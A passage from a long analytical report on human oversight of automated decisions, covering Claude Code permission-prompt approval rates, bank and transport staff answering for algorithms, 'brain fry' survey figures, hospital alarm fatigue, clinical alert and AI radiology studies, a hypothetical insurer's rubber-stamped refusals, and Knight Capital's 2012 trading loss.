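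Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers had little reason to worry, because a destructive command in a test environment would hurt nobody they knew. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. If those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it were mostly fast clickers, part of the drop reflects who they were rather than how long they had been approving prompts.

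Many users stop approving individual commands altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In an earlier analysis of millions of interactions, which Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises, Anthropic found that experienced users approved fewer single steps but interrupted the agent more often. Blockchain News gives the figures. New users let the agent proceed without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns, compared with roughly 9% for experienced users. (A turn is, roughly, one instruction and the work that follows it.)

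As people gain experience with the agent, they move from management by consent to management by exception. Handling exceptions replaces routine approval, but the developers whom Park and colleagues observed kept planning.

The higher interruption rate may partly reflect longer turns rather than closer monitoring, because experienced users let the agent work for longer and so have more opportunities to interrupt each turn. If an average turn lasted five minutes for a new user and ten for an experienced one, rates of 5% and 9% would mean one interruption per 100 minutes for the new user and one per 111 minutes for the experienced one. People who disliked the tool may also have left long before their 750th session, so the two groups may differ in more than experience. Interruption counts also omit the times when a user should have interrupted and didn't.

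### Staff who answer for the software's decisions

Many people who work alongside automated decisions cannot stop the agent or rewrite its code, as a developer usually can, and their jobs have changed differently from developers' jobs.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces. All five finance workers dealt with software that approved or refused loans. Bank staff had once made these decisions themselves, but now their job was to explain the software's decisions to customers. One banker said customers asked her why they had been refused, although the system had made the decision. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell them that he didn't know why and was sorry.

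Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed natural disasters or problems with medical insurance. They could tell from experience that the software had missed something important, but they had few ways to add the context or change the result. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a caseworker who meets the cleaner at the front desk, believes what he says about his payslips and recognises an exception that the rules missed, but can't reopen his claim.

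Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority, because workers answer for outcomes they no longer control. Madeleine Clare Elish had described a similar problem in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". She compared the person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

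Some of the management workers had more authority but found that using it took extra work. A recruiting director said that his team usually accepted the software's recommendation, and that only those who disagreed had to explain why. A caseworker with full power to overturn refusals would face the same pressure to agree if she had to write a paragraph for each override but only click a button to confirm. A low override rate in such an office would be weak evidence of how often the software was right.

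The interviews can't show how common these arrangements are, because Lee and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers and spoke to only five or six people from each field. Each field also had its own type of software, so differences between bankers and doctors may reflect their professions as well as who makes the decision. Even so, the bankers are more like caseworkers than the software developers are, because they deal with software that decides about members of the public, they did not choose it, and a mistake harms the person in front of them.

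Welcman and Zalmanson (2025), in *The Shock Absorbers of Algorithmic Management*, describe another job that does not fit well under either planning or exception handling. In their case study of a public transport service run partly by algorithms, managers and operators mediated between the software and the drivers. They protected drivers from the pace the software set, interpreted its unclear instructions and put its performance assessments into context. They also encouraged a sense of professional community among the drivers. The conflicts they dealt with concerned the allocation and pace of work, communication, the organisation of work and the assessment of performance.

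This mediation may never appear in a record of exceptions. An instruction can satisfy every rule in the system and still need a manager to make it workable, and no one logs an override when the manager explains it to a driver. An employer that counted only flagged cases and overrides would therefore underestimate the staff it needs. Welcman and Zalmanson studied a single service, but they conclude that employers should invest in people's capacity to mediate as well as in algorithms.

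### A survey of "brain fry"

These jobs may also be tiring in new ways. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, March 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 workers at large American companies. The figures come from the Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI. The article uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or supervising AI tools too much.

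According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had ever experienced "brain fry", which the survey question defined as mental fatigue from excessively using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Participants described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. A finance director said that after going back and forth with an AI tool, they could no longer tell whether the result made sense and had to return to it the next day.

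The question's wording limits what the 14% can mean. Someone who had one bad afternoon a year ago should answer yes, and so should someone who goes home exhausted every night. The question combines using AI with overseeing it, so the figure isn't a rate for supervisors. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their own fatigue. The question would also miss strain from boredom. Mitchell and colleagues quote a developer who complained that approving an agent's steps had become "stultifying", and a person that bored might truthfully answer no.

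The comparisons between groups are more useful for judging oversight. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* gives the following figures.

| Group | Difference from other respondents |
|---|---|
| Workers with high oversight demands | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| Workers who reported brain fry | 33% more decision fatigue, 39% more major errors |
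| Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks | 15% lower burnout scores |
| Workers whose employers valued work-life balance | 28% lower fatigue scores |

The BCG team identified oversight as the strongest driver of cognitive strain, but they surveyed people only once, so they could not see whether anyone's fatigue rose after taking on more oversight. Senior staff and people in demanding jobs may supervise more AI tools and also be more tired for other reasons. Bedard told Axios that the team did the work partly because they saw the problem in people known as high performers, who may well have heavier workloads to begin with. The Decoder describes the intention to quit as rising from 25% to 34%, but a single survey can only compare people who reported brain fry with people who didn't. Someone who already wants to leave may also find the work more exhausting.

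More mental effort is not necessarily a bad sign, either. A caseworker who opens every payslip works harder than one who confirms each refusal as soon as the page loads. An office that judged its oversight by how relaxed the reviewers felt might reward the second caseworker. The information overload is more worrying, because it suggests people had more to read than they could take in.

The figure for major errors is self-reported, so it leaves out errors that supervisors never noticed. People with brain fry may make more mistakes, or they may be more aware of them. To learn whether strain makes supervisors miss more, researchers would have to measure strain and missed errors in the same people. Anthropic's experiment counted missed dangers and the BCG survey asked about fatigue, so neither can show whether tired reviewers missed more.

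Reviewers' fatigue may depend more on their employer than on the amount of oversight they do. The difference in fatigue between people whose employers valued work-life balance and people whose employers didn't was more than twice the difference associated with heavy oversight. This comparison is rough, because the scores may not measure exactly the same thing and contented employees may rate everything more favourably.

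Rates of brain fry also differed by department, at 26% in marketing and 6% in legal work. Such figures are imprecise when groups are small. If 100 respondents worked in marketing, for example, the 26% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Still, with differences this large, it would be unwise to apply the overall average to caseworkers, whose work may be more like a lawyer's than a marketer's.

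Respondents said they became more productive when they went from one AI tool to two. Perceived productivity peaked at three tools and fell beyond four. The BCG team recommend a cap on the number of agents one person uses at once. Their finding is a poor basis for a specific limit, because people who use five tools probably do different jobs from people who use two, and people can feel productive while making mistakes. The number of tools is also a poor measure of a caseworker's workload, because she may use only one tool that sends her hundreds of claims.

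BCG's commercial interest is harder to interpret than Anthropic's. BCG sells help with AI, so it might be expected to play down AI's harms, but it can also sell advice to employers who worry about exhausting their staff, and the survey gives them a reason to seek it. BCG recommends that companies stop tying productivity measures to how intensively people use AI. That is sensible regardless of BCG's interests, since such measures reward people for producing more output than they can check.

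### More output to review

The Straits Times article, a column from the Financial Times, mentions an eight-month study of generative AI at an American technology company, where a surge in productivity came with "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". Eight months is long enough for the novelty of a tool to wear off, which is an advantage over a one-time survey. But the study covered only one company, which may have reorganised teams, changed managers or set new targets in the same period, and those changes could also have affected the results. Staff at technology companies can often choose how much AI they use, so the finding may not apply to caseworkers, who have to take whatever is in the queue.

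The column plausibly attributes the fatigue to AI agents speeding up work that people still have to direct and review. It adds that Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. If AI doubles the number of changes, a senior engineer must spend twice as long on reviews or half as long on each. Her employer may record the extra changes as a productivity gain without recording the effect on reviews.

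Some developers respond by going back to writing code themselves. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues found it "mentally much less taxing to just code it up manually" than to keep correcting the agent. Caseworkers can't decide 10,000 claims a day by hand, but they could decide a difficult claim from scratch instead of starting with the software's proposed refusal.

Researchers at Microsoft and Imperial College London, led by Lara Shemtob, expect supervision of this kind to spread. They argued in the journal *Occupational Medicine* that, as AI takes over routine tasks, human work may shift towards "stewardship", problem-solving and emotional labour. People who now work independently might have to manage several AI agents. UKTN's *Supervising AI agents could have 'hidden challenges' say researchers* (2026) reports their warning that supervising AI will become a hidden load unless employers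 measure it and build it into people's roles. They also expect uncertainty about who is responsible for what to cause stress and anxiety.

Shemtob's team offered this as a forecast and an argument. Shurrab and Jonsson similarly describe a path on which planners keep all their old duties, take on the new work of checking AI, and burn out. They derived this path from earlier theory about conflicting job demands, and none of their 12 companies was on it. The mechanism in both accounts deserves testing, but their agreement adds little evidence that it is already happening.

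An office could test it fairly easily by recording how long supervision takes before and after a change in the software. If caseworkers spend two hours a day on flagged claims and their other duties have not shrunk by two hours, the office has added to their workload, even if the software has saved time elsewhere. The office would also need to count the time caseworkers spend explaining decisions to claimants, which could be considerable, judging by the bankers' experience.

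### Repetitive work and burnout

Handing work to software can also make a job easier to bear. In the BCG survey, burnout scores were 15% lower among workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks. Bedard and her co-author Gabriella Kellerman told Axios that burnout is chronic workplace stress that leads to exhaustion, negative feelings about work and lower effectiveness. The Decoder distinguishes emotional exhaustion from cognitive strain. The same software could therefore reduce the first and increase the second, and a survey that asked only about stress in general might find no change.

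This result has the same weakness as the rest of the survey. People who can choose which tasks to hand over probably have more control over their jobs in other ways, which may itself protect them from burnout. Still, copying figures from one form to another for eight hours plausibly wears people down, and they may feel better when they no longer have to do it.

Caseworkers may gain less than the figure suggests. The benefits software settles most claims without them, which removes a lot of dull work. But most of its flags are false alarms, and a caseworker who clears one genuine overtime payment after another still has a repetitive job. Her burnout may depend more on which claims the software flags than on how many it settles alone.

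## Hospital alarms, clinical alerts and insurance reviews

Intensive care nurses have much the same problem as a caseworker who clears one genuine overtime payment after another. Bedside monitors measure a patient's heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure day and night, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Most of these alarms need no action, but occasionally one means the patient is dying.

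In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient at a prestigious American medical centre. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the hospital name for alert fatigue, had contributed to the death. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recounts the case.

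### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day per occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

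Nurse researchers compared 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms with the stored recordings and found that 88.8% were false.

| Alarm | What the monitor reports | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | The heart quivers instead of beating | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for five or six seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more fast beats that start in the lower chambers | 3,861 | 86.8% |
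| Pause | No heartbeat for three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more beats from the lower chambers at a moderate rate | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 96.7% |

Accuracy varied widely between types of alarm. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation were right about two times in three, while those for ventricular bradycardia were right about one time in 30. Nurses therefore have good reason to respond differently to different alarms. But the fibrillation alarms came from only 19 patients, so their accuracy could easily differ in another hospital.

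One patient produced 45% of the alarms that the researchers checked. That patient's heart signal was weak in most of the electrode readings, and the software kept failing to count the beats. But even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

A correct alarm that needs no action is also a false alarm from the supervisor's point of view. Of the ventricular tachycardia alarms, 502 were correct, but 334 of these came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 sounded the same as the rest. They involved six patients, five of whom died. About one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 320 therefore signalled an emergency of this kind.

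Staff could have prevented many of the alarms by using different settings. Guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm, and the manufacturer had set the alarm for it to appear as a silent message. The hospital had changed the message to two beeps, and this alarm accounted for more than a third of those the researchers checked. Another patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. The patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the repeated warning about the irregular rhythm.

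In Sheridan's scheme, these adjustments are part of instructing, one of the tasks people seem to spend less time on when a system runs continuously. A nurse who answers an alarm every four minutes has little time to work out which limit is triggering the alarms.

A nurse may also lack the information to judge an alarm from the screen. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity from seven angles but normally displayed only two. Movement, such as brushing teeth, can produce a pattern that looks like a fatal rhythm. In eight of the 51 false fibrillation alarms, only one of the seven readings was clean enough to show that the alarm was false, and that reading was often not on display. The nurse would have had to print out all seven or go and look at the patient.

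*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) cites an estimate that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms. That would be just over four hours of a 12-hour shift, or about 80 seconds per alarm for a nurse with two patients at the San Francisco alarm rate. The 35% estimate and the alarm rate come from different hospitals, so the time per alarm is only a rough guide to the workload.

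Drew and colleagues began with the alarms that sounded, so they could not count emergencies that set off no alarm. Monitors have one safeguard that the benefits office lacks. They make a continuous foghorn sound when interference becomes so bad that the software stops looking for abnormal rhythms. This nearly follows Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously, but it covers only failures that the monitor can detect.

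### Response times after needless alarms

Large numbers of false alarms do not by themselves prove that nurses respond more slowly. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports a study that looked for this effect by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. The researchers counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly described the child's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable, compared with 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

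More accurate sensors would have removed only some of the needless alarms. In intensive care, 95.4% of heart-rate alarms were correct, but only 1.0% needed action. Usually the child's heart rate had crossed the limit, but the child was fine. Low-oxygen alarms were more useful, with 38.6% needing action.

Bonafide and colleagues then measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, when an alarm sounded and no clinician was with the child. They included only types of alarm that could signal a threat to life, and grouped the results by the number of needless alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

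| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

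In intensive care, the typical response became much slower. On the ward, the median barely changed, but the slowest tenth of responses went from at least 25 minutes to more than an hour. A hospital that tracked only the median would have missed these longer delays. In a statistical model, both higher groups had significantly slower responses than the lowest group but did not differ significantly from each other.

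Alert fatigue is one possible explanation for the pattern. A child who sets off many alarms may also have a busier nurse, and the study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the child was. Or the nurse may know that the child kicks the sensor off every few minutes. In that case she is using evidence sensibly, much as the caseworker does when she demands more evidence before overturning an unflagged decision.

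Alarms reached her phone as text messages containing only a room number and the word "monitor". About one in 100 of these messages on the ward needed action. She had to answer the alarms but could not change their limits without a physician's order.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed only on weekdays between nine and six, and often chose nurses whose patients had unusually many alarms. Four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras. The study measured response times, not harm to children, so it can't show how many of the long waits were dangerous.

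A later, larger video study by the same group found that the average response took more than ten minutes and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable, according to *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary by AHRQ, the American agency for healthcare research. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response time varied with how long the nurse had been working, how severe the child's condition was, how many patients the nurse had and how tired she was. A simple target for response times would penalise slow responses to children in no danger, which may be good judgement, as well as slow responses at the end of a shift, which are harder to defend.

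Hospitals are also extending continuous monitoring to less ill patients, using wearable sensors. The results from the children's ward suggest that this will produce many more needless alarms, because emergencies are rarer among these patients. A 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found 48 studies that examined alerts from such devices. The effects were negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four, though these counts don't show how large the effects were. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched the alarms off, so nobody was supervising the monitoring system.

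### How many heart monitors one person can watch

Some hospitals employ *monitor watchers*, nurses or technicians who watch a bank of heart displays and call a patient's nurse when something looks wrong. They have no bedside duties to interrupt them, but each is responsible for 16 to 72 patients, depending on the hospital, according to Veeva's *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*, a clinical trial record.

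Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of this number in a randomised trial, *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*. Each of 42 experienced technicians and nurses watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The displays used recordings from real patients, and participants also wrote up events and made phone calls, as they would at work. During the session, one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, and the researchers timed how long the participant took to report it.

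Segall and colleagues found that people watching more patients took longer to report fibrillation and did worse at their other tasks, including recognising less serious events. Those with 48 patients missed the researchers' goal of reporting the fibrillation within 20 seconds significantly more often than any other group.

This is stronger evidence about workload than the study of children's nurses because the researchers randomly assigned who would be busy, so sicker patients or less able staff are unlikely to explain the delay. Watchers depend on the automatic alarm because checking all 48 displays within 20 seconds would leave them about 0.4 seconds for each.

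The trial is less useful for choosing a staffing limit because its 42 people were split into five groups of eight or nine, and each person faced only one emergency. A commentary by AHRQ mentions a study in which watchers responsible for more than 40 patients took significantly longer to identify serious events. That is a reasonable warning, but Segall's team tested no loads between 40 and 48 patients, and response times were already rising at lower loads. A load of 72 patients per watcher is well above any that the trial tested.

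In a later study, Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) simulated abnormal heart rhythms in working hospital units. Responses slowed as nurses' perceived workload rose, and experience made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate these factors from everything else happening on the units. Still, the finding gives managers little reason to assume that experienced staff can safely take on more patients.

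Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, gave each technician up to 48 patients, the load with the worst results in the trial. From March 2014 to April 2015, its central unit received monitoring orders for 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. According to Cardiovascular Business, the unit detected changes in heart rate or rhythm in 79% of patients within an hour of a call to the emergency team. At the clinic, more experienced technicians supervised on site and helped to interpret difficult readings, whereas each person in the trial worked alone. Their help may have made 48 patients more manageable, but the clinic did not compare different loads.

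The notifications amount to about four per patient, which suggests that the technicians kept many needless alarms from the nurses. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives* credits the programme with both benefits in its title. But the clinic also required doctors to give a standard reason for putting a patient on a monitor, which probably reduced the number of people monitored unnecessarily. The effect of this requirement is hard to separate from that of the technicians.

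Moving the watcher to a central room also has a drawback. A watcher on the ward can walk over to the bed and see that the patient is brushing his teeth, or reattach an electrode, while a remote watcher has to phone a nurse who may have four other patients.

### Reminders and drug warnings

Doctors also receive on-screen alerts. Prescribing software warns them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and patient record systems show reminders about vaccinations or overdue tests. These alerts rarely need a response within seconds, so they resemble the benefits office's flags more than bedside alarms do.

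*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why doctors dismiss so many clinical alerts. One is overload, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they responded to at first. An employer would reduce overload by sending fewer useless alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

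The study covered three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. The software had shown them 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. Overall, clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug warnings.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had received the same reminder about the same patient within a year. Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each increase of five percentage points in the share that were repeats.

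If the first of these associations is causal, adding reminders soon reduces the total number a doctor accepts. Suppose a doctor sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four, she would accept 14%, or 0.56, and with five, 9.8%, or 0.49. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit. This resembles the invented benefits office, where reviewers received the most errors under the loosest flagging rules but caught the fewest.

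The association may not be causal, because clinicians with more reminders may have patients for whom the reminders are less suitable. Overload also does not easily explain why clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit, and had more alerts to deal with in total, accepted more reminders.

The amount of work made no measurable difference, but Ancker's team measured it by the number of patients and visits in a year. A doctor with a moderate annual total can still have a frantic afternoon and dismiss every reminder, which the annual figure would not show. The trial of monitor watchers measured workload by the number of patients they were watching when the emergency happened, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

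Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no sign of desensitisation, in which responses start high and then decline. However, they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Recruitment alerts do little to help doctors treat the patient in the room, so doctors may start ignoring them sooner than they would reminders about overdue tests.

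The result about repeats is the most useful one for the benefits office. If a claimant works overtime every month and the office has already checked it, the caseworker learns almost nothing new from another identical flag. Removing repeats would also be fairly safe if the software still flags a change in the pattern.

Acceptance rates cannot show how often clinicians made the right decision. A doctor who overrides a drug warning may know that the patient has taken both medicines safely for years, and the researchers did not judge individual warnings. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of warnings and physicians 0.2%, a more than fourfold difference, but both groups dismissed nearly all of them.

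Timing affects whether people read an alert. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. They did want some alerts, and one said doctors would appreciate a single message when all of a patient's blood results were back, since they spent so much of the day tracking results.

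Some of the clinicians reported less fatigue from alerts they considered useless. One said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey could therefore find little alert fatigue in a hospital where staff had stopped reading the alerts.

### AI as a filter or a second reader

AI systems that interpret medical images add a task for the clinicians who supervise them. The AI can add errors or help catch them, depending partly on whether it reads an image before or after the clinician does.

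For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who worked on or with AI in English healthcare. Some described software that removes scans that look normal so that specialists can concentrate on the rest. A healthcare manager worried that once the software labels a scan normal, "no one cares any more", and the patient returns six months later with something that was plainly visible on the scan. The manager had instead wanted AI to check scans that people had already read.

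The order in which software and a radiologist check scans can greatly affect how many tumours they miss. Suppose 1,000 scans include ten with a tumour, and the software and the radiologist each detect 80% of tumours independently. If the software first removes the scans it classifies as normal, it passes on eight of the ten tumours, and the radiologist finds 6.4 of those on average, so 3.6 are missed. If the radiologist reads every scan first and the software then checks her work, she finds eight and the software flags 1.6 of the two she missed. If she accepts every correct flag, they find 9.6 tumours and miss 0.4.

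The gap depends on the radiologist and the software making different mistakes. If both miss the same two tumours, both arrangements find eight. The filter also saves the radiologist a lot of reading, while the second check adds some because she must check the software's false alarms. A hospital with a long backlog may reasonably choose the filter if faster results save more patients than the extra misses harm. A clinician told Macrae that AI would be safer for conditions that doctors have several chances to detect, since a single miss can be fatal when the time for treatment is short.

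A common compromise is to let the software decide when it is confident and send the uncertain cases to a person. A technology developer among the interviewees pointed out, however, that neural networks, the type of software behind most of these systems, can be highly confident and wrong. The radiologist never sees those cases, so she cannot catch the errors by reading more carefully.

A result of "nothing found" does not always mean that a scan is normal. A regulator described software that might recognise 100 abnormalities but be unable to recognise a normal scan. A patient with an abnormality outside those 100 would get a clean result. A supervisor needs to know which conditions the software checks for before deciding how far to rely on a clean result.

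AI can increase radiologists' workload even when it is used as a second reader. Macrae's interviewees worried about software that requires a radiologist to cross-check each highlighted area on a chest X-ray. One clinician did not want a triage system if it would fill his list of urgent cases with junk. The software could therefore improve detection in a quiet department, where someone has time to check the extra marks, but reduce it in a busy one.

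### Training and authority to override

Macrae uses the term *supervisory degradation* for inadequate organisational support for the people who supervise automated systems. A skilled and conscientious radiologist may still be a poor supervisor if her hospital has not taught her how the software fails or given her a way to record that she disagrees with it.

One clinician interviewed thought that learning to read an AI system should be as basic as learning to read an X-ray. A patient representative said that clinicians must be able to override the software or add information to it. The representative had a rare condition that very experienced consultants had never seen, and doubted that an algorithm would recognise it either. A human factors expert distinguished between using a device and supervising a system, and suggested a new role of "AI nurse" for the supervisors.

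These needs are plausible, but clinicians voiced only some of them. Six of the 35 interviewees were clinicians and 17 were regulators or people who set standards. The interviews took place between August 2019 and August 2021, so they predate today's generative AI tools. Many of the concerns were about what might happen, and the interviews don't show that training would make clinicians catch more errors.

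The studies of alarms support the point about authority more directly. The nurses at the children's hospital needed a physician's order to change a limit, even though they saw every alarm it produced. In San Francisco, nurses could adjust some settings for individual patients but often didn't. Staff had switched on the monitors' pacemaker mode, which helps the software recognise heartbeats correctly, for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. Besides permission to change the settings, nurses therefore need to know about them and have time to use them.

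### A doctor's signature on every refusal

Health insurers face a similar problem when software proposes which claims to refuse and a doctor signs the refusals. With no alarm sounding and no patient in the room, the doctor can approve the proposals at almost any speed, and the insurer can still describe each one as reviewed by a physician.

A hypothetical insurer uses software that flags 3,000 claims a day for refusal because the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis. A doctor spends two hours a day signing the refusals, or 2.4 seconds on each. Reviewing them all properly, at ten minutes per file, would take 500 hours a day.

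The insurer might reply that these refusals need no medical judgement, because the software only applies a published list of the treatments covered for each condition. This is reasonable for some claims. A doctor doesn't need to read a medical history to see that a clinic has sent the same bill twice, and she could do more good by checking the rule for such refusals than by signing each result. By the same arithmetic as in the benefits office, finding no wrong refusals in a random sample of 300 files would put the error rate below 1%. Reading the sample would take 50 hours, instead of 500 hours every day.

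But an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 30 wrong refusals a day. Suppose a clinic mistypes one digit of a diagnosis code. The claim now fits the rule for refusal, and only the patient's file shows that she needed the treatment. The doctor could recognise the mistake and has the authority to correct it, but can't open the file in 2.4 seconds. Checking a sample of claims would help this patient only if her claim were in it, and the insurer would have to stop telling patients that a doctor had reviewed each claim.

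Appeals provide little information about how many refusals are wrong. If 2% of the 3,000 patients appeal and 70% of them win, the insurer reverses 42 refusals a day. The insurer may treat this 1.4% of all refusals as its error rate, while a critic may cite the 70%. Neither figure is reliable, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while others may be too ill or may not know that they can. If the appeal decisions are correct, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere between 1.4% and 99.4%.

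The harm also depends on when the insurer refuses coverage. A refusal after treatment leaves the patient or the clinic with a bill, but a refusal before treatment may delay or prevent the treatment itself. The insurer then has much less excuse for relying on appeals to correct its mistakes, because a patient who wins an appeal after three months may have become sicker by then.

Signing times are more informative here than in most of the other settings. Nobody can read a medical file in 2.4 seconds, so an average that low shows that the doctor did not review most of the claims individually. A longer time would show much less, because a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else.

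## Trading controls and transaction alerts in finance

With more time, the insurer's doctor could review refusals properly, but no one could approve every order from a trading program that sends hundreds a second. Banks and brokers therefore set limits in advance on the size, price and number of orders, and their staff deal with the alarms.

Financial firms also use software to monitor their customers' payments for signs of money laundering. Each alert stays in a queue until an investigator opens it. An investigator may have weeks to review each alert but far too many alerts to review, whereas a trading firm can lose large sums while its staff work out what an alarm means.

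### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and nobody tested the feature again.

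In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. On 1 August, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could not detect that the parent orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

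Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. According to the SEC, making the emails part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

This is plausible, but the meaning of the emails was much clearer afterwards. They arrived about once every 55 seconds and named a feature that Knight had not used for nine years. The SEC does not say how many such emails staff received on a normal morning, so staff may have learned to ignore them or may never have had a reason to open them. Sending the emails to more people would not have helped in either case, because nobody was assigned to read them.

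Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these built up at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. The screen staff were watching did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and its data lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

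Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on Power Peg on those too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's technicians faced much the same dilemma as the air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's exercise, but each minute they spent looking for evidence cost the firm about $10 million on average. The router normally handled about 1% of American share trading, so disconnecting it without good reason would have let customers down. Still, five minutes of needless disconnection would probably have cost Knight far less than five minutes of faulty trading. The firm could have decided beforehand that technicians should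 disconnect the router before diagnosing a fault.

Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. But when its compliance staff assessed the firm's controls in 2011, they mainly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal a missing control. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system concerned but did not check whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

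### Citigroup's $444 billion basket
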